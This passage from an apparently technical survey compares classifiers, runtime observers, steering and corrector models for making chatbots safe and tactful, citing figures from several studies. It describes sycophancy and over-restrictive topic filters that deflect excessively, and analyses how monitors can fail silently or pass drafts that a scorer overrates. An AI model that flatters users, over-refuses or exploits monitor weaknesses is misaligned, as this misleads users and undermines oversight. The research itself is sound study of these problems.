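In the two-stage version, a classifier checked both the user's message and the chatbot's draft, and if it flagged either, the system changed the subject. The alternatives that altered training were:

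- Data filtering, which removed offensive examples, or all the posts of authors who were often offensive, before pretraining began.
- Control tokens, which labelled each training example with a property such as "safe" or "calm", so that developers could request that property later.
- "Baked-in" safety, which kept the offensive examples but replaced the reply in each with a change of subject, so that the model learned to deflect without a classifier.

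To make the test hard, the researchers paid crowd workers to goad chatbots into offensive replies. The chatbots failed more often once the researchers told workers to ask open questions about sensitive subjects instead of swearing. Each version of the chatbot then continued 180 of these dialogues, and three people judged every reply. The table gives the share of replies they found acceptable and the share of comparisons in which crowd workers preferred that version to the original for a long conversation.

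| Version of the 2.7-billion-parameter chatbot | Acceptable replies | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.0% | – |
| With an older classifier | 78.2% | 55% |
| With a new safety classifier | 87.2% | 45% |
| With a classifier trained on goading dialogues | 94.4% | 47% |
| With that classifier and a sensitive-topic filter | 96.6% | 51% |
| With the sensitive-topic filter only | 73.3% | 37% |
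| Baked-in safety, added by fine-tuning | 75.6% | 46% |
| Baked-in safety, from pretraining onwards | 68.3% | 45% |
| Control token for gender-neutral wording | 55.6% | 50% |

The separate layer was clearly safer. The new safety classifier raised the share of acceptable replies to 87.2% when it ran as a layer, but only to 75.6% when the researchers used it to prepare data for training safety into the model. The best classifier had an advantage because its training dialogues came from the same goading exercise as the test. It would probably do worse against unfamiliar tactics.

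Most versions were about as engaging as the original. In the table, only the filter that avoided politics, religion, drugs, medical advice and dating or sex shows a significant loss. It changed the subject in 8.0% of the chatbot's turns in ordinary conversations, compared with 0.3% for the best safety classifier. That fits the experience with Zo, but the evidence is mixed. Adding the ordinary safety classifier to the topic filter brought the preference back to 50%, even though the system changed the subject just as often. Xu and colleagues could not explain why.

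The evidence on data filtering and most control tokens is weaker because the researchers tested them on models with only 400 million parameters to save computation. Removing individual offensive examples cut the share of replies that a classifier flagged from 15.9% to 5.8%. Removing offensive authors discarded far more data, about 70%, yet left 11.1% of replies flagged, apparently because many otherwise civil people are sometimes offensive. Filtering can also leave a model with no examples of how to answer hostility, and these chatbots often copied the user's wording.

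Using control tokens to request a "calm" style cut flagged replies from 16.1% to 3.8% on Reddit threads, but it did not raise the share of replies that people accepted on the goading dialogues. People accepted 60.0% of the calm replies there, compared with 62.2% of replies from the same model with no style requested. The tokens did affect behaviour, since requesting a hostile style lowered acceptance to 21.1%.

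The baked-in model trained from the start is an even clearer example of how an automatic score can mislead. The classifier flagged just 0.1% of its replies to Reddit threads, but the model had changed the subject in 97.2% of them, and a reply that proposes a new topic is unlikely to offend anyone.

Xu and colleagues note that a separate classifier can improve independently and then work with any chatbot. In the table, replacing the classifier raised the share of acceptable replies from 78.2% to 94.4% with no change to BlenderBot. They also point out that the system has to load and run two models, which takes more computation and makes it harder to share. Anyone who downloads an open model can also leave out the classifier, and without it 55.0% of BlenderBot's replies are acceptable. They argue that, in the long run, a conversational agent should itself recognise when what it is about to say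 is unsafe.

Easy removal matters a great deal for open models, but it is hardly an objection for a company that runs its own chatbot, because users can't switch the classifier off. The 2020 experiment gives little support to the argument about recognition. The chatbot that had learned when to deflect still did worse than a chatbot that hadn't but was paired with a good classifier. The result may be different for much larger models.

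Even the best combination failed in 3.4% of the goading dialogues. When asked whether it had a least favourite country, one two-stage version answered that it lived in the United States and hated it there, and the classifier did not flag the reply. All the judges were English speakers in the United States, so the scores reflect one set of norms. Because a change of subject counted as acceptable, the test measured whether replies gave offence but not whether they were tactful.

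### How the Grounded Observer works

Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati designed the Grounded Observer for conversations in which tact matters and failures build up slowly. They took the idea from robotics, where engineers often don't fully trust a learned controller. A separate monitor overrides any movement that would take the robot outside a set of safe states, such as a movement towards a hot stove. If the monitor works, a robot that starts in a safe state stays in one.

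In the conversational version, the language model proposes a reply and a program called the observer decides whether to release it. Let *s* be the state of the conversation, including its history, and *a* a possible reply. If the model alone would give *a* the probability π(*a* | *s*), then Ramnauth and colleagues define the supervised system by

π′(*a* | *s*) ∝ π(*a* | *s*) × 1[*a* is admissible in *s*].

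The last factor is 1 when the observer accepts the reply and 0 otherwise. Rejected replies therefore have no chance of reaching the user, and accepted replies keep their relative probabilities. No program can check every possible reply in advance, so in practice the observer checks a draft, and the model generates another if the observer rejects it.

To examine a draft, the observer first turns it into numbers, which the paper calls features. A feature might measure the reply's length, its warmth, or how often the user has been ignored so far. Some features come from word counts and others from trained models. Written rules, called overlays, then set conditions on the features. Each overlay has a tolerance for how far a reply may fall short before the observer rejects it. Operators can add or change overlays without retraining the language model.

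In the paper's example, a reply must have an empathy score of at least 0.50 when the user's estimated frustration passes some threshold. Suppose the frustration estimate is 0.82, which is high enough for the rule to apply. If the model drafts a reply that scores 0.21 for empathy, it falls short by 0.29, while a draft that scores 0.47 falls short by 0.03. What happens next depends on the tolerance.

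| Empathy score | Shortfall | Tolerance 0.05 | Tolerance 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 0.29 | Rejected | Rejected |
| 0.47 | 0.03 | Released, possibly with advice for later replies | Rejected |

A strict tolerance suits rules that should almost never be broken, such as a ban on harmful content. Applied to matters of style, it would reject responses so often that the conversation became slow and stiff, so a looser tolerance is better there.

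After rejecting a draft, the observer prompts the model to write another and specifies which rule the draft broke. The developer can limit the number of attempts, and if none passes, the system can fall back on a prepared action that fits the situation. The observer can also reject a draft because its confidence in its scores is low or because two rules conflict.

Ramnauth and colleagues also propose extensions. In one, the observer would simulate the next few turns before releasing a reply. When a user says nobody would care if they disappeared, a suggestion to get some rest may look kind, but a simulation might show that such conversations often get worse. In another, several observers would judge each draft separately, and if they disagreed, the system would ask a question or admit uncertainty.

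### Three deployments

The 2026 paper describes three earlier applications of the observer. For small talk, Ramnauth and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with and without it. They used the same one-sentence system prompt as before and added an observer that checked length, tone, specificity, coherence and offers of help. The volunteers from the first experiment held 50 more conversations without knowing which system they were using. The researchers found that the supervised replies were shorter, more positive, less specific and more coherent than those of GPT-3.5 alone.

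They then put both versions into Jibo, a tabletop robot. Twenty-five people had three conversations with each version, in random order. Twenty-one complained that the unsupervised robot's replies were long-winded and too eager to help, while 23 called the supervised robot's replies relevant, natural or human-like. One said the supervised robot made small talk better than most of their friends would. Another 100 people watched videos of five of the participants and rated the robot on ten-point scales. The supervised version scored 1.53 points higher for human-likeness, 1.50 for naturalness, 1.01 for responsiveness and 1.84 for casualness.

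These differences are sizeable, and the random order and online raters make them more credible. But the experiment compared an observer that had detailed criteria with a prompt that contained none of them. A third version, with the same criteria in its system prompt but no observer, would have shown how much the observer contributed.

The autism study put a robot into the homes of autistic adults to help them practise small talk. Each day, at a time the participant chose, the robot held several short conversations and gave feedback after each. The observer had strict rules against emotionally intense language and abrupt changes of topic, and looser ones about pace and repetition. It also supervised the feedback, so it had to keep criticism clear and respectful.

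Some of the rules governed whether the robot should speak at all. A camera counted the people in the room, and a sound classifier was meant to distinguish live conversation from television. If several people seemed to be talking, the robot skipped the session. In the 2026 paper, Ramnauth and colleagues say that holding back was often the most important safety behaviour. It is also basic manners, which a filter on text can't provide.

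Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2025), in *A Robot-Assisted Approach to Small Talk Training for Adults with ASD*, report that participants enjoyed the week of training and made notable progress in starting conversations and making eye contact. The abstract mentions no comparison group or robot without the observer. Practice, novelty or the robot's company could have produced the same improvement, so the result is weak evidence that the observer helped.

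In the school deployment, a robot worked for a month in a room where pupils from kindergarten to fifth grade went to calm down. It offered small talk, breathing exercises, exploration, drawing and storytelling. Each activity had an observer with its own rules, and a higher-level observer determined when to start, stop or switch activities. The content followed templates, so the observers mostly controlled timing. They checked for long silences, repeated refusals and fixation on one subject.

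Ordinary politeness sometimes made things worse in that room. Open-ended questions suit a calm child but can overwhelm a panicking one, and the robot sometimes had to interrupt a child who was stuck on a distressing subject. A good reply that arrived late could seem dismissive. Such delays are a drawback for a system that corrects itself by rewriting its replies, although people in the small-talk experiment often took the supervised robot's pauses for thoughtfulness.

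The 2026 paper gives no outcome figures for the school and describes no comparison condition, so only the small-talk study offers comparative evidence in these accounts. Ramnauth and colleagues acknowledge that the three cases don't show that the observer is better than other methods, and present them as proof that such a system can run in real settings.

### What the observer can guarantee

The 2026 paper argues that training, prompts and filters only make bad behaviour less frequent, and that enforcement during the conversation can set limits on it. This is correct for some rules. For example, a program can guarantee that no user receives a reply over 40 words, which a system prompt or fine-tuning can't, because it can count the words exactly and block any longer reply.

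Empathy is different because the program has to estimate it. The observer can guarantee that every released reply scored at least 0.45, but the score may be wrong, and Ramnauth and colleagues acknowledge that enforcement may then "fail silently". Such scores can be rough, as in the small-talk system, which measured tone with VADER, a program that rates the sentiment of words and sentences by fixed rules. A rule-based program may give a sincere condolence a low score because it mentions a death. *More than Chit-Chat* does not report how well its automatic measures agreed with human raters on individual replies.

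Regeneration can make these errors worse. Suppose the empathy scorer is right on average, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 0.10, and every draft the model writes has a true score of 0.40. With a required score of 0.50 and a tolerance of 0.05, every draft should fail, yet each has about a 31% chance of scoring 0.45 or more. If the observer allows three further attempts and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the four drafts passes is about 77%. Regenerating until a draft passes therefore partly selects for drafts that the scorer has overrated. The difference between tolerances of 0.05 and 0.01 is also small compared with errors of this size.

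A developer could allow fewer attempts and use the fallback sooner. But a prepared fallback is a canned reply, with the same drawbacks that canned replies had in 2020. A more accurate scorer would be a better remedy, but showing that it is accurate enough would take the same kind of testing that the paper describes as insufficient in other methods.

The small-talk experiment did not really test enforcement either. Of the 250 replies in the supervised text conversations, the observer flagged 106 (42.4%) but released them with advice for the model's later replies. It forced the model to rewrite only 14 (5.6%). To save time, the system decided partly at random whether to force a rewrite, and it never allowed more than three attempts. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from reminding the model of the criteria during the conversation. System prompts seem to work better with such reminders,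 but the experiment shows only that they lower the risk of replies that break the criteria, not that they reliably prevent them.

The observer's clearer advantage is that people can inspect it. An operator can read the empathy rule, see which score caused a rejection, and change the tolerance the same day. If a reply turns out badly, the operator can use the records to find out whether the rule was missing, the tolerance was too loose or the score was wrong. Ramnauth and colleagues also point out that guarantees in robotics depend on sensors that can fail. Engineers can often measure a distance sensor's error by comparing its reading with the true distance, but an empathy score can only be checked against people's opinions, which differ.

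## Steering the model's choice of words as it writes

A filter or an observer checks a draft after the model has written it. A steering layer changes the model's computation before the model selects each word, so the system doesn't have to discard drafts and start again.

For every word or piece of a word in its vocabulary, a language model first computes a number called a logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

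*P*(word *i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ),

where *z*ᵢ is the logit of word *i* and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software picks a word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because of the exponential, adding 1 to a word's logit multiplies its odds by about 2.7, and adding 1.5 multiplies them by about 4.5. A steering layer can therefore make a word more or less likely without forbidding it. A blocklist that works during writing is the extreme case, in which the software lowers a word's logit so far that the model can never choose it.

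### Two early methods

*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) introduced PPLM, which steers a model with a small classifier attached to its internal activations. The classifier is either a list of words or a single trained layer. Before each word, PPLM computes a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the stored activations would most increase the classifier's estimate that the text has the desired attribute. It shifts the activations that way, usually three to ten times, and then recomputes the word probabilities. These shifts alone soon produce unrealistic text that scores well on the classifier, so PPLM also penalises departures from the original model's probabilities and mixes the old and new distributions.

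All those gradient steps make PPLM slow. GPT-2 XL took 0.06 seconds to generate a word or word piece on its own and 3.1 seconds with PPLM in a test by Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*. Their own method, also called GeDi, took 0.095 seconds. It uses a small language model trained on labelled text, so that the small model can predict the next word under a "polite" label or a "rude" one. If *x* is the text so far plus a candidate word, and the two labels are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

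*P*(polite | *x*) = *P*(*x* | polite) ÷ (*P*(*x* | polite) + *P*(*x* | rude)).

A text four times as likely under the polite label as under the other label gets a score of 80%. GeDi multiplies the large model's probability for each candidate word by this score raised to a power, and a higher power steers the output more strongly. At each step, the small model runs twice, once for each label, whereas an ordinary classifier would have to run once for every word in the vocabulary.

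### DExperts

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, combine the logits of three models. The first is the base model. The second, the expert, is a model tuned on good text, and the third, the anti-expert, is one tuned on bad text. If their logits are *z*, *z*⁺ and *z*⁻, the next-word distribution is

softmax(*z* + α(*z*⁺ − *z*⁻)),

where α sets the strength of the steering. Suppose that only three words could begin a reply and that α is 1.

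| First word | *z* | *z*⁺ | *z*⁻ | Combined logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 19% | 59% |
| Sure | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 31% | 36% |
| Whatever | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 51% | 5% |

For "Whatever", the expert's logit is 2.0 below the anti-expert's, which cancels the base model's preference for it. With α at 2, the probability of "Whatever" would fall to 0.2% and that of "Sorry" would rise to 82%. The two tuned models affect the result only through the difference between their logits. So if both were tuned on online comments, their shared habits of style and subject would largely cancel, leaving mostly what distinguishes good comments from bad ones.

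DExperts can also steer away from words that are harmless in themselves. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the toxic model gives "her" a higher probability than "his" after "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". Neither word would be on a blocklist, but "her" is more likely to lead to a description of violence, and contrasting the models makes "her" less likely to be chosen.

To limit the damage to fluency, the system first discards words to which the base model assigns a very low probability, and the other two models can only reorder the rest. Steering therefore can't introduce a tactful word if it was among those discarded.

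To test the method, Liu and colleagues tuned copies of GPT-2 on about 1.4 million comments that no annotator had called toxic and 160,000 that at least half of the annotators had. They generated 25 short continuations for each of 10,000 non-toxic prompts, then counted the prompts with at least one continuation that the Perspective API scored 0.5 or higher for toxicity. They also measured fluency by perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average loss of a larger GPT-2 model predicting the text. Lower perplexity usually means more natural text.

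| Method, with GPT-2 Large | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| PPLM (tested on 1,000 prompts) | 51.8% | 32.6 |
| Expert on its own | 46.4% | 40.6 |
| Further training on non-toxic web pages | 36.0% | 31.2 |
| GeDi | 21.7% | 60.0 |
| DExperts with the anti-expert only | 19.1% | 52.0 |
| DExperts | 12.8% | 32.4 |

With DExperts, about a third as many prompts produced a toxic continuation as with further training, at almost the same perplexity. The two methods used different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of steering. Further training used only the least toxic 2% of a collection of web pages, while DExperts also used examples of toxic text. The rows for the expert alone and the anti-expert alone suggest that much of the advantage came from those toxic examples. Liu and colleagues found that with only about 650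 toxic comments, DExperts did roughly as well as GeDi.

DExperts doesn't need access to the base model's internals. Using only the 100 most likely words at each step from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI offered only as a service, it cut the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 51.5% to 11.1%. However, it has to run two extra models for every word. Human raters also saw a smaller benefit than the automatic scores suggest, judging DExperts less toxic than plain GPT-2 only 10% more often than the reverse.

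### The costs of a low toxicity score

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) investigated this difference between automatic scores and human judgement in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. They combined PPLM with filters on the training data and output of a 1.4-billion-parameter model. Together, these reduced the share of non-toxic prompts with a toxic continuation from 44% to 1%, according to the Perspective API. PPLM alone reduced it to 25%, a much better result than in Liu and colleagues' test.

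Human annotators agreed that the corrected models were less toxic overall. But when Welbl and colleagues showed them continuations from the most strongly corrected models with toxicity scores above 0.75, the annotators judged most of these to be false alarms. This is partly because false alarms make up a larger share of high scores when toxic text is rare. Among the continuations that scored above 0.5 from the model with the most strictly filtered training data, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Lowering the scores further would have meant steering the model away from mentioning gay people.

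Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, measured that kind of damage for PPLM, GeDi, output filtering and further training on non-toxic text. They compared GPT-2's perplexity on harmless tweets before and after correction. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities. Before correction, GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on tweets in African American English as on equivalent tweets in white-aligned English. GeDi at its strongest setting raised that ratio to nearly 400.

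When crowd workers compared the generated continuations, every corrected model also did worse on prompts in African American English, especially at staying on topic. All four methods depend on labelled comments, so they inherit the bias in those labels. Many toxic comments also attack minorities, which links the names of those groups to toxicity in the data. Like Zo's topic filter, these methods can therefore make a chatbot rude to particular groups of users, even as its toxicity score falls. GPT-2 is far behind current models, but any steering method that learns from biased labels can have the same problem.

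### A lookup table of polite words

A newer method shows how much judges' ratings of politeness depend on vocabulary. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses a table that scores each word by how much more often it appears in one kind of text than in other text. At each step, the system takes the model's 100 most likely next words and adds 1.5 to the logits of the higher-scoring half. It trains no extra model, and a word's score is the same in every context.

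An and colleagues tested the table on requests from Wikipedia that people had rated for politeness. They used it to steer Llama 3.1 8B towards polite, neutral or impolite text, and GPT-4o judged which kind each result was. With the table, the model wrote the intended kind 77.2% of the time, compared with 68.8% for DExperts, 56.7% for a written instruction and 22.1% for GeDi. Shuffling the scores among the words lowered accuracy by 25 to 36 percentage points, so the gain came from which words had high scores.

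The comparison with written instructions is weak evidence about chatbots, because An and colleagues used base models, which often follow instructions badly. Text steered by the table had higher perplexity than text from the instructed model (25.9 against 18.6). Human judges confirmed that a similar table could control reading level, but only GPT-4o judged politeness. Still, the method ignores context altogether, so its success suggests that GPT-4o was judging little more than polite wording.

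### Adding a direction inside the network

Activation steering changes the model at an earlier point in its computation. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every word as a long list of numbers, called an activation. To find a direction for politeness, researchers run the model on polite and rude examples, average the activations at one layer for each group, and subtract:

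*w* = mean of polite activations − mean of rude activations.

While the model writes, the method adds α*w* to each activation *h* at that layer. If each activation had only two numbers, a polite average of (3, 1) and a rude average of (1, 2) would give *w* = (2, −1). With α = 0.5, an activation of (1, 1) would then become (2, 0.5). Real activations have thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same. The later layers work from the altered activation, so the change can affect meaning as well as wording. The method needs no classifier while the model runs, but it requires access to the model's internals, which companies seldom give to outsiders.

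Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared such methods with prompting and fine-tuning in *AxBench*, using 500 concepts and two versions of Gemma 2, an open Google model. Each method had to make the model include a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria: including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero. The table averages the results over the two layers tested in each model.

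| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by another language model | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| SFT (20 concepts only) | 0.68 | – |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1, which learns a direction and when to apply it | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference of averages | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.16 | 0.17 |

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits activations into many features, each of which gives a direction for steering. Steering with these features did worse than steering with a simple difference of averages, and both did far worse than prompting. With every method, stronger steering also made the model worse at following the instruction. The larger model responded much better to prompts but no better to steering, so the gap between prompting and steering may be even wider in today's best models.

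Two papers from May 2026 revise this ranking. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used labelled examples to choose better features from the sparse autoencoders. This brought the autoencoders close to LoRA's score, but prompting still scored higher. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) treats a prompt as a form of activation steering and trains a small model to imitate the prompt's effect, varying the strength from word to word. The method compared favourably with prompting on AxBench and at giving the model a persona, but prompting remained better for complex instructions. A rule of manners with exceptions is probably closer to a complex instruction than to a persona.

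AxBench has only limited relevance to manners. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that its concepts lean towards particular words and miss higher-level ideas. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) adds that AxBench's instructions were a general sample rather than tests designed for each concept. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) notes that the benchmark checks for side effects only by scoring fluency and instruction following.

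### Tone and flattery

Tone is one of the easier things to steer. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested many style traits on a Qwen model and a Llama model. Formal and informal tone were among the ten most effective directions for both, while screenplay format and rhyme were among the ten least effective. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) steered formality in nine languages, including some, such as Amharic and Georgian, that were not used to find the direction. About 90% of the texts stayed in the intended language. The rest mostly switched to English, especially when steered towards informality.

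Steering strength is hard to set here as well. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026), people rated text steered towards emotions such as joy and anger, and the strength of the steering had a large effect on how comprehensible they found the text.

Flattery is harder, because agreeing with a user is often correct. Researchers call the fault sycophancy, which includes giving up a right answer when the user objects. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) describes the usual method as taking the average difference between activations on sycophantic and non-sycophantic prompts and adding it at every word. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) reports that steering reduced sycophancy in all 30 configurations tested.

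However, a lower rate of agreement can be misleading. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) also measured agreement with factually correct statements and found that steering with a direction built from averages reduced that agreement too. The model's activations differed between deference and justified agreement, but the steering direction overlapped equally with both. A chatbot corrected in this way would flatter less but also contradict people who were right.

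Other directions may avoid this problem. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) used directions that other researchers had made for roles such as a sceptic or a judge, rather than for reducing sycophancy. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that these directions reduced sycophancy 68% to 98% as much as a purpose-built one, and that the model stayed accurate when the user was correct. But the same paper found no usable direction for giving in to pushback in the two small models it studied. Whether steering reduces sycophancy seems to depend heavily on the model and on how researchers find the direction.

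### Why tact is harder than vocabulary

*Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) describes recent theories that treat politeness as a trade-off between giving accurate information, making the listener feel good, and appearing both kind and honest. In a reply to the bereaved user, the best next word depends on whether the reply has already offered condolences, which a constant push towards sympathy does not take into account.

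Suppose the reply already contains one good condolence, and the unsteered model would begin another sympathetic sentence 10% of the time. A layer that adds 1.5 to the logits of only the words that could begin such a sentence raises that chance to 33%. If the same chance applies after each further sentence, the average number of extra condolences rises from 0.11 to 0.5. The reply becomes preachier, even though no single word is rude or out of place. Weaker steering would reduce the number of extra condolences but also make the first one less likely.

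DExperts is less prone to this than a lookup table, because its expert and anti-expert both process the text so far. They could favour sympathetic words less once the reply has offered condolence, if their training examples showed this pattern. Comments labelled only as toxic or non-toxic would teach them little about it. *Steer Like the LLM* succeeds with a different steering strength at each word, which also suggests that a constant push is part of the problem. But even a variable push has to be applied before the full reply exists, while a second model that examines the whole draft can check whether it answers the question.

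Steering away from bad text is also a poor way to get good text. Liu and colleagues tried to make GPT-2 write positive continuations of prompts that it had always continued negatively. Using both the expert and the anti-expert made 36% of the continuations positive, compared with 4% for the anti-expert alone. They also steered a sentence-rewriting model towards positive language. Given a review that praised a restaurant's food but complained about its very rude staff, the model produced "A very nice restaurant", which is fluent but leaves out the complaint.

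## Second models that advise the writer or rewrite the reply

A developer can use a second language model to rewrite the finished draft of a reply, rather than steering each word as it is generated. The second model can also run before the draft is written, to give the answering model the norms that apply to the user's message. Neither method changes the answering model's weights, so both are outside layers. Unlike a filter, the second model adds its own wording or information, so its mistakes can end up in the reply.

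### Learning to correct a draft

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligner*, trained small models to correct the replies of other models, most of them larger. They collected about 27,000 questions, generated answers with several open models, and had GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and human annotators revise the answers to make them more helpful, harmless and honest. Answers that already met the written principles stayed as they were. Each of the resulting 50,000 examples contains a question *x*, a draft *d* and a corrected answer *y*. Training lowers the average of

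−log μ(*y* | *d*, *x*),

where μ is the probability that the corrector gives to the corrected answer. This is the ordinary SFT loss with the draft added to the input. The corrector first practised copying drafts unchanged on part of the data, and this warm-up improved its later corrections.

Ji and colleagues argue that correcting a reply takes less ability than writing one, because the corrector can concentrate on what is wrong and doesn't have to work out the answer. The curt reply to the bereaved user shows why this is plausible. A small model can copy the reply's practical details and add a condolence, even if it could not have worked out the details itself.

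The mathematics supports part of this argument. The probability that the user receives *y* is a sum over all the drafts that the answering model might write:

π′(*y* | *x*) = Σ μ(*y* | *d*, *x*) × π(*d* | *x*).

Suppose the answering model writes the curt draft with probability 0.2 and the corrector turns that draft into the tactful reply with probability 0.5, both unrealistically large numbers. This route alone gives the tactful reply a probability of 0.1, and other drafts can only add to it. The loss for the two models together is therefore at most −log 0.1, or 2.30, of which 1.61 comes from the draft and 0.69 from the correction. Training the corrector reduces only the 0.69 and doesn't require access to the answering model's weights, so one corrector can work with many models, including those that companies offer only as a service.

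The argument is weaker when the draft is missing information the corrector doesn't have, because a small model can add a missing condolence more easily than a missing fact.

### How well Aligner worked

The researchers trained correctors with 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters and tried each on 11 answering models. GPT-4 and crowd workers compared the corrected replies with the originals. The score is wins minus losses as a share of all comparisons, so 50 wins, 20 draws and 30 losses give +20%. On two sets of mostly harmful questions, the 7-billion-parameter corrector averaged +23.8% for harmlessness and +21.9% for helpfulness. The paper's abstract gives a much higher helpfulness figure, 68.9%, which matches the average of two other tests, on empathy and on summarising dialogues.

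The empathy test, which is the closest to manners, consists of 1,300 messages from people feeling emotions such as sadness, pride, anger or embarrassment. The same corrector scored +27.7% when it revised GPT-4's replies and +95.0% when it revised those of Llama 2 70B Chat. When one user wrote that his dog had soiled the floor, Llama 2 replied as though it owned the dog and said it was worried the dog might be sick. The corrected reply began with sympathy and asked how the dog had been behaving.

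Other corrections are less convincing. When an angry parent complained that a daughter had watched YouTube against the rules, Alpaca, an early open model, advised taking away her tablet privileges. The corrector replaced this with five sentences about understandable anger, honest conversation and the importance of communication, which is close to the preachy reply in the bereavement example. Another user had built a shelf from odd parts. Llama 2 congratulated him adequately, but the largest corrector lengthened the reply and ended it with a rambling offer to lend "an ear (or two)".

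A preference for longer replies might explain some of the gains, but it cannot explain all of them. The corrector raised the average length of GPT-4's replies from 80 to 128 and Claude 2's from 26 to 90, but it cut Llama 2 70B's from 286 to 210. A blind human evaluation by Ji and colleagues gave results close to GPT-4's, but it covered helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, not empathy. GPT-4 may also have favoured replies in its own style, since it had written some of the training corrections.

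To compare the corrector with inside layers, the researchers fine-tuned three versions of Alpaca-7B, one each with SFT, RLHF and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model. They compared each version with the original Alpaca plus a corrector. The table gives the results on their own correction data, where positive numbers mean the corrector did better.

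| Aligner compared with | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | +23.1% | +0.4% |
| RLHF | +24.4% | +21.9% |
| DPO | +49.1% | +0.1% |

On three public preference datasets, the corrector also beat RLHF and DPO on both measures, by between 3.4% and 33.3%. The models trained with RLHF or DPO tended to give cautious answers or to miss a danger while adding helpful details. But Alpaca is a weak model by today's standards, and the corrected system used two models while the others used one. The experiment shows that correction can compete with simple versions of fine-tuning, but not that a corrector would beat the much more elaborate training behind a current chatbot, or add much to it.

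The corrector also beat a system that wrote five or ten drafts and kept the best. Its margin on the empathy test, averaged across eight answering models, was about 70% against both the five-draft and ten-draft versions. The Grounded Observer regenerates a draft until one passes, but this result suggests that rewriting can produce replies that repeated drafting rarely does.

An operator can also adjust the corrector. When the researchers instructed it to prioritise empathy, judges preferred its revisions of GPT-4's replies to the plain corrector's by 17.7%. Steering its activations changed how much of each draft it rewrote, from copying the draft unchanged to revising it heavily.

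Training a corrector takes few resources because the amount needed doesn't grow with the size of the answering model. Ji and colleagues estimate that training a 70-billion-parameter model with DPO takes 11 times the resources of training a 7-billion-parameter corrector, and that RLHF takes 22 times. Each reply then takes more resources to produce, because the corrector has to process it too.

*MICo* (2024) also trains on rewrites, in an approach it calls "Education for Societal Norms". It labels 2,850 entries as acceptable or unacceptable and pairs each unacceptable one with an acceptable rewrite. Besides marking a reply as rude, as a label does, a rewrite shows the model what a polite person would have said instead.

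### Correcting one sentence at a time

A user of Aligner sees nothing until the answering model has finished its draft and the corrector has started on its own version. *Stream Aligner* (Lou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) shortens this wait by correcting one sentence at a time. The answering model writes a sentence, the corrector copies or rewrites it, and the answering model continues from the corrected text. In the paper's tests, Aligner took ten times as long as Stream Aligner to produce its first word.

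The arrangement also leaves more of the work to the larger model. If the corrector opens the reply to the bereaved user with a condolence, the answering model can take account of it when writing the practical advice. However, the corrector has to assess each sentence before the rest of the reply is written. It can detect that the reply has offered condolence twice, but it can't predict whether the next sentence will finally mention the phone contract.

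Lou and colleagues report that a corrector with 2 billion parameters improved Llama 2 70B Chat's helpfulness by 41.2% and its harmlessness by 36.0%, again measured as wins minus losses. Both figures come from one of eleven settings, which differed in how many rounds of correction the system ran. The table shows some of the others.

| Round | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +46.9% | −30.6% |
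| 3 | +76.1% | +9.7% |
| 4 | +73.4% | −23.1% |
| 7 | +41.2% | +36.0% |
| 10 | +9.9% | +22.2% |

Harmlessness was worse than without correction in six of the seven rounds before the one that produced the headline result. Lou and colleagues attribute the fluctuations to unstable evaluation and the later fall in helpfulness to replies that became too wordy. A developer who picked the best round after seeing the scores would probably get a less impressive result on new conversations. The paper compares the method with SFT and DPO only on mathematics problems, so it offers no evidence that sentence-by-sentence correction teaches manners better than fine-tuning.

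### Checking plans against a chosen set of rules

Some chatbots now act as agents, planning several steps and carrying them out with other software. An agent can be inconsiderate without writing a rude word, for instance by booking a steakhouse for a vegan's birthday, and rewriting its message afterwards would not undo the booking.

*Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego* describes an overseer that examines an agent's plan before the agent carries it out. Users choose one or more sets of rules, called constitutions, such as a vegan lifestyle, Jewish dietary law or suitability for schoolchildren, and set how strictly each applies on a scale from 1 to 5. A separate minimum standard of ethics always applies. If a plan conflicts with the rules, the overseer can block it, revise it or ask the user what to do. The developers also built a prototype site where people can share constitutions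 and adapt each other's.

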